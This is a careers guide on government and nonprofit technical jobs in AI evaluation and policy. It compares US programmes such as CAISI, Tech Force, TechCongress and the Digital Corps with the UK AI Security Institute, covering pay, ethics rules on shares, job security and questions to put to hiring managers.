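The U.S. Digital Corps has a good record but may not reopen soon. As of May 2026, it had not brought in a class since President Trump returned to office, according to Nextgov/FCW. In July, the program's *Apply* page still showed only that the 2025 round had closed.

In that round, applicants had to be US citizens or nationals who had finished a degree or similar programme within about two years. They also needed either a year of relevant experience or an advanced degree in technology. Experts reviewed their résumés and a project that took up to two hours. Those who passed had a phone interview and then met agencies. The Digital Corps accepted three résumé pages, one of them for education, but a résumé of that length would get an applicant rejected from Tech Force.

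The latest U.S. Digital Corps graduates worked mostly on public services. Nextgov/FCW's *U.S. Digital Corps graduates largest class of fellows yet* (2026) describes a redesign of the FedRAMP website, a faster search engine for medical papers, and a dashboard on organ transplants. The dashboard was a form of oversight, and the programme's director, Chris Kuang, credits it with reducing the number of organs that went to patients out of turn.

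### When the fellowship ends

A fellowship may not lead to a job. TechCongress had placed over 130 fellows by the end of 2025, and 35 of them, about a quarter, became full-time congressional staff. That figure doesn't include any fellows who went to agencies or nonprofits that work on AI.

The Digital Corps, which the government designed to lead to permanent posts, has a much higher rate. *Celebrating the largest-ever U.S. Digital Corps graduating cohort* (Kuang, 2026) reported that 87% of the 71 graduates were staying in full-time government roles. Both programmes' figures are self-reported, and the Digital Corps percentage leaves out anyone who quit before graduating. But the gap is large enough that programme design probably explains some of it.

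The Presidential Innovation Fellows programme doesn't arrange jobs for fellows afterwards, although many find them. Tech Force appointments can last up to four years but carry no right to another federal job. *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs* (Newhouse, 2026) describes a bill that would make it easier for fellows to move into permanent posts. Without it, they generally have to compete like anyone else. Ordinary federal hiring takes about 100 days, according to LawAI, so someone on a one-year fellowship should be applying for the next job by about the eighth month.

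### Working at NIST without a NIST job

Researchers can also work at NIST without joining its permanent staff. CAISI's Applied Systems team, which studies how AI performs in real use, takes part in the NRC Research Associateship Program even while the team has no vacancies. The National Academies run this programme for recent PhD graduates, and NIST's posts are for US citizens. Applications open each February and August. Applicants propose a project with a NIST adviser, so they should contact the team well before the deadline.

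Under the Professional Research Experience Program (PREP), universities and research associations use NIST funding to employ students and researchers, who work alongside NIST staff. One example is the *NIST PREP Research Associate in Performance of Machine Learning and AI Implementation* post at SURA, a university research association. That job is in economics and life cycle analysis and has little to do with testing frontier models, so applicants should check what the project involves and not just whether the title mentions AI.

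NIST also hosts guest researchers, whose own employer or grant usually pays them. A guest needs a NIST scientist who wants to work with them. A joint project might be the easiest way for an engineer at a university or a company to start.

### Options for people who are not US citizens

Most of the American jobs are closed to non-citizens, including permanent residents. The main exceptions are some research posts, fellowships and think tank placements. NIST can accept foreign guest researchers after a security review, and some PREP posts are also open to foreign researchers. Congressional fellowships and think tank placements may accept some permanent residents or people with permission to work, depending on the programme and the host.

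The UK AI Security Institute is the closest foreign equivalent to CAISI. It hires engineers and researchers to test frontier models and study safeguards. Its job adverts have encouraged people to apply even if they don't meet the civil service's standard nationality rules. Security clearance can still be an obstacle, particularly for someone who hasn't lived in Britain for long.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models. It has recruited technology specialists on fixed-term contracts. Applicants for these jobs must be EU citizens and know two of the EU's official languages. Unlike CAISI, the office has the legal power to demand information from AI companies and fine them.

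## Pay, job security and the decision to apply

Most of these jobs pay less than an engineer could earn at an AI company, though the amounts vary a lot between programmes.

| Route | Pay | Date of figure | Benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI technical staff, Washington or San Francisco | $121,785 to $197,200 | February 2026 | Federal benefits, depending on the type of post |
| Tech Force | $130,000 to $195,000, or $150,000 to $200,000 | December 2025 | Federal benefits |
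| TechCongress, early career | $78,000 a year | Mid-2026, for the 2027 class | Up to $425 a month towards health insurance |
| TechCongress, senior | $100,600 a year | May 2026, for the 2027 class | Up to $425 a month towards health insurance |
| Horizon, junior fellow | $78,000 a year | July 2026, for the 2027 class | $17,000 stipend in place of benefits |
| Horizon, fellow | $130,000 a year | July 2026, for the 2027 class | $17,000 stipend in place of benefits |
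| Horizon, senior fellow | $190,000 a year or more | July 2026, for the 2027 class | $17,000 stipend in place of benefits |
| UK AI Security Institute | £65,000 to £145,000 | August 2026 | Pension contribution of 28.97% of base pay |

The CAISI range comes from FreshGovJobs' *Member of Technical Staff, Frontier Assessment* (2026), a copy of the notice that was open from 3 to 23 February. The minimum of that range appears to be the Washington rate. On NIST's San Francisco pay chart (2026), the lower of the two advertised bands starts at $133,060 and the higher one at $184,950. Both end at $197,200, so an engineer near the top of the lower band would gain very little pay from a promotion.

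Tech Force has two pay ranges because news outlets reported its launch differently. Federal News Network's *OPM seeks early-career talent for ‘Tech Force’ federal hiring initiative* gave the lower range and put most recruits at GS-13 or GS-14. MeriTalk gave the higher one. Its $200,000 maximum is probably rounded, since it is above the ceiling on ordinary federal salaries. A recruit's pay depends on the grade and the city. The Department of Commerce's *U.S. Tech Force Fellowship Program* (2026) sets the department's fellowships at GS-14, though the department's bureaus can use other grades. GS-14 starts at about $157,000 in San Francisco.

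Some annual rates overstate what fellows receive because the fellowships last less than a year. According to TechCongress' *The Congressional Innovation Fellowship*, early-career fellows get $6,500 a month from January to October, which comes to $65,000. Senior fellows serve the full year, according to an advert from America's Future (2026). Horizon's junior fellows serve six months and earn $39,000 in salary, based on the terms in Binghamton University's *Apply for the Horizons Fellowship and Launch your Tech Career* (2026).

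*Research Scientist (Biological Models), Chem-Bio*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, lists a top salary of £145,000, made up of £74,605 in base pay and a £70,395 technical allowance. The allowance is ordinary pay that staff can spend as they like, but the institute calculates its pension contribution on base pay alone. The contribution still adds about £21,600 a year.

### The $197,200 ceiling

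Federal law caps ordinary government salaries at level IV of the Executive Schedule, the pay scale for the most senior officials. OPM's *Salary Table No. 2026-EX* (2026) puts level IV at $197,200, which is also the maximum for NIST's top pay bands. The cap for 2025 was $195,200, the top salary listed in NIST's *Apply on USAJobs*, a December 2025 notice for a CAISI research scientist.

Some people give the federal maximum as about $250,000, which is higher than the salary ceiling for engineers. The America First Policy Institute cites $250,600 for 2025. That was both the salary at the top of the Executive Schedule and the most an ordinary employee could receive that year, including awards and bonuses. The top of the schedule is now $253,100. Agencies can pay bonuses of up to 25% of salary without OPM's approval, so an engineer at the salary ceiling could in principle make $246,500.

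A few posts can pay more than $197,200. The limit for senior scientific posts is $209,600, or $228,000 at agencies with a certified appraisal system, according to the Federal Register (2026). An OPM rule from August lets agencies pay people in critical posts up to $253,100, and more if OPM's director agrees, according to ModernAction's *Critical Position Pay Authority* (2026). But an agency can cut that extra pay, and the employee can't appeal. The CAISI notice didn't offer any of this higher pay, so applicants should plan on the advertised range and ask whether a bonus is possible.

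### What two years could cost

The America First Policy Institute, citing the pay-tracking site Levels.fyi, puts median pay for software engineers at AI companies at over $500,000 a year. The site's totals normally include shares and bonuses as well as salary.

Suppose an AI company offers an engineer $500,000 a year, with $300,000 in salary and $200,000 in shares. CAISI offers the same engineer $197,200, the most it can pay in salary. The split between salary and shares is only an illustration, and the results ignore tax.

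| What happens | Loss over two years |
|---|---|
| Two years at CAISI, if the shares turn out to be worthless | $205,600 |
| Two years at CAISI, if the shares keep their value | $605,600 |
| Two years at CAISI, if the shares double in value | $1,005,600 |
| Dismissal after six months, then a similar company job at once | $151,400 |
| Dismissal after six months, then six months without work | $401,400 |
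| Dismissal after six months, then a year without work | $651,400 |

The first result is just twice the $102,800 salary difference. The shares matter much more, but nobody can know what they will be worth.

Dismissal after six months is less costly than it sounds. If the shares keep their value, an engineer who is dismissed then loses more money than one who serves the full two years only if they spend about 11 months or longer out of work afterwards. Someone AI companies are keen to hire would probably find a job sooner. They would still need savings to live on, and they would have given up a good job for six months of government work.

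The pay comparison is very different for people outside AI companies. An engineer who earns $180,000 at a bank might not take a pay cut to join CAISI, and an academic would often get a raise.

### Shares and later jobs

Section 208 of the federal criminal code bars government employees from working on matters that directly and predictably affect their financial interests. An engineer who owns shares in an AI company usually has to sell them or stay out of work that affects the company. Staying out is difficult at CAISI because only a few companies make the models it tests. The America First Policy Institute says AI experts hesitate to join the government partly because they might have to sell most of their shares.

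Tech Force has a more generous arrangement for people on leave from partner companies. Many hold stock awards that vest, or become theirs, in instalments while they remain employed by the company. A separate law, section 209, forbids anyone outside government to pay federal employees for their government work, and OPM asked the Justice Department whether vesting would break it. The Office of Legal Counsel concluded in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) that it generally would not, because the awards reward earlier work at the company.

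In the example above, an engineer who kept $200,000 a year in vesting shares would lose $205,600 over two years instead of $605,600. But the opinion rests on several assumptions:

- The company is large and publicly traded. The lawyers did not consider start-ups.
- It made the award before any discussion of the employee joining Tech Force.
- The employee stays out of every matter that affects the company.

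OPM also told the lawyers that recruits would work on "discrete technology projects and not in policymaking positions". This is awkward for anyone who hopes to use Tech Force to influence AI policy. The more say a recruit has over which AI systems an agency buys, the harder it is to justify the recruit holding the shares.

Ethics experts were sceptical of the arrangement. Cynthia Brown, of the watchdog group Citizens for Responsibility and Ethics in Washington, objected in Nextgov/FCW's *DOJ clears the way for government to hire technologists* (2026) that recruits "may still be beholden to an outside employer". Recusal deals with obvious conflicts, such as a Microsoft manager choosing between Microsoft and Google, but does much less about an engineer who goes easy on the whole industry because they expect to return to it. LawAI adds that ethics offices may have to review conflicts case by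 case, and that their conclusions can change if a fellow's project changes.

Technologists can generally leave government for an AI company, with limits on what they can do there. A former employee may never represent the new employer before the government on a specific contract, agreement or dispute that they worked on personally and substantially while in office. Other restrictions start before they leave. A CAISI engineer who begins negotiating for a job at OpenAI, for example, has to stop working on matters that affect OpenAI. This will come up often in Tech Force because, according to Fortune (2025), its partner companies have agreed to consider former fellows for jobs.

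Congress has its own ethics rules. TechCongress fellows sign a statement that they have no disqualifying conflict of interest, according to TechCongress' *Application & Fellowship Resources*. About a third of fellows later work in industry, mostly in policy roles.

### How secure the jobs are

The CAISI notice was for a term appointment. NIST can extend it up to four years without making the employee compete for the job again, but it does not have to.

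The trial period is a bigger worry. NIST may require a year's trial, during which it considers the employee's performance and conduct, its needs and goals, and the efficiency of the federal service. NIST dismisses the employee at the end of the year unless they have received written certification that keeping them "advances the public interest". A good engineer could therefore lose the job because priorities had changed, or conceivably because nobody had completed the paperwork. CAISI lost two directors in 2026, so the person who hires an engineer may well have left before the certification is due.

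NIST's recent hires had little job protection in early 2025. In February, news outlets reported that the agency was preparing to dismiss as many as 500 people, mainly those still in their trial periods, and that the AI centre was among the targets. The cuts in early March affected around 70 people, so most of the recent hires kept their jobs, but they worked for weeks without knowing whether they would.

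Tech Force fellows do not have much more job security. The Commerce Department can end their appointments early for misconduct, poor performance or "administrative reasons", or because the project has finished.

The House bill to ease fellows into permanent jobs, which Newhouse reported on 16 November 2026, comes from Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat. If Congress doesn't pass it by early January, he will have to introduce it again.

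The president could do something similar without Congress. LawAI recommends an executive order giving fellows "non-competitive eligibility", which former Peace Corps volunteers already have. For one to three years after finishing, a qualified fellow could take a permanent post without competing against the public. This would help only people who complete the programme, and agencies would still decide whether to hire them, so fellows should still plan for their terms to end.

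### The case for and against going

In *AI policy in the US government*, 80,000 Hours generally advises against taking a low-level civil service job as a first step into AI policy, because reaching a senior one usually takes a long time. It makes an exception for people who already have a lot of relevant experience from outside government. But it considers implementation a bigger bottleneck than good ideas in many cases. It also argues that even fairly junior staff can make a big difference, because decision makers often defer to experts.

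These views are compatible. The advice against junior posts assumes that influence comes with seniority, which is true of most of the civil service. It is less true of a CAISI evaluator, who can brief officials on a model in their first year because few other people in government have tested it. A Tech Force engineer modernising a payroll system is much closer to the junior posts 80,000 Hours has in mind. That engineer may do useful work, but will probably have to wait or change roles before working on AI governance.

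80,000 Hours also warns that government jobs carry a higher risk of accidental harm than most other work in AI governance. Government policies affect many people and are hard to reverse. One such harm it describes is giving the impression that somebody is managing a risk when nobody is. An evaluator could easily do this, since a model that passes a weak government test may look safer than an untested one.

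Tests also go out of date. 80,000 Hours compares this to the opioid laws Congress passed in 2016 and 2018, which dealt primarily with prescriptions. Deaths kept rising through 2022, partly because the danger had shifted to illegal fentanyl. A test for last year's cyberattacks could fail the same way, which is a good argument for having engineers in government who can tell when to replace it.

A harder problem is what to do when the government wants something an engineer thinks is wrong. Such conflicts led to the 21 USDS resignations of February 2025 and contributed to Matthew Johnson's departure from the Pentagon. Anyone thinking of joining now has good reason to consider these cases, especially if their work would involve sensitive personal data or military systems.

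The usual reply is that empty posts make things worse. In *Walkinshaw Statement on Trump Administration’s Band-Aid Solution to Rebuild Federal Tech Talent*, Walkinshaw accused the administration of firing or forcing out thousands of technologists, and said the government had lost critical knowledge as a result. He was criticising the dismissals, but the government also loses expertise when technologists resign.

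This argument is more convincing when people listen to the person in the post. The warnings about Grok apparently had some effect at GSA and very little at the Pentagon. An engineer whose superiors ignore such warnings may do more good by leaving, particularly if staying makes a bad decision look well tested. Judging when to leave is easier before starting the job, so applicants should decide then what they would refuse to do, and save enough to be able to quit.

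Burnout is a more ordinary reason to hesitate. 80,000 Hours describes long hours, low job security and high turnover, and says staff repeatedly have to win over new bosses. People who dislike networking may find Washington exhausting even when the technical work is good.

### Evaluators, think tanks and company safety teams

An engineer who wants to work on frontier models can also join a company's safety team. These teams have the best access, because they can study a model while it is still in training and help fix it before release. The companies also pay far more than the government. But a company decides what its safety staff can publish and whether to act on their findings, and staff who own its shares have a financial interest in its success.

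Nonprofit evaluators such as METR, which tests frontier models for dangerous capabilities, don't answer to the developer in that way. But like CAISI, they need the developer's permission to test an unreleased model, and a developer that dislikes the results can refuse next time. CAISI has the advantage of working with agencies that hold classified information, but by late 2026 it had stopped publishing, while outside evaluators still could, subject to their agreements with developers.

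Think tanks usually have the least access to models and the most freedom to argue for a policy. Horizon's rates, which also cover its think tank placements, suggest an experienced specialist can earn $130,000 or more. 80,000 Hours recommends junior think tank jobs as preparation for Congress or the executive branch, because they let people publish and get to know others in Washington. It also suggests contractors such as RAND, which does research for federal agencies. People often move between contractors and government when their party is out of power.

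The UK's AI Security Institute offers staff early access to frontier models, a direct line to the prime minister's office and opportunities to publish, according to its *Careers* page. For an engineer willing to live in Britain, it currently looks like a better place to work than CAISI, although the page listed no open technical roles.

### Questions for a hiring manager

Many of these risks depend on the particular post, and a hiring manager should be able to answer most of the following questions:

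- What would the new engineer work on in the first six months, and does it involve frontier models? Many Tech Force posts are ordinary software jobs.
- Who uses the team's findings, and what did they last change because of them?
- Who can edit the findings or stop their publication?
- Is there a trial period? If so, who signs the certification, when do they decide, and how many people failed to get it last year?
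- Which budget pays for the post, and until when? CAISI has little money, and Tech Force agencies have to find fellows' salaries themselves.
- What pay band and step would the offer be at, and can the agency add a bonus? Near the ceiling, there is almost no room for later raises.
- Which shares would the engineer have to sell, and which projects would they have to avoid? The agency's ethics office should answer this in writing before the engineer resigns from another job.
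- What happens when someone objects to an assignment on ethical grounds?
- Why did the last two people leave the team, and where did they go? If the manager can't say, it is worth finding those people and asking them.
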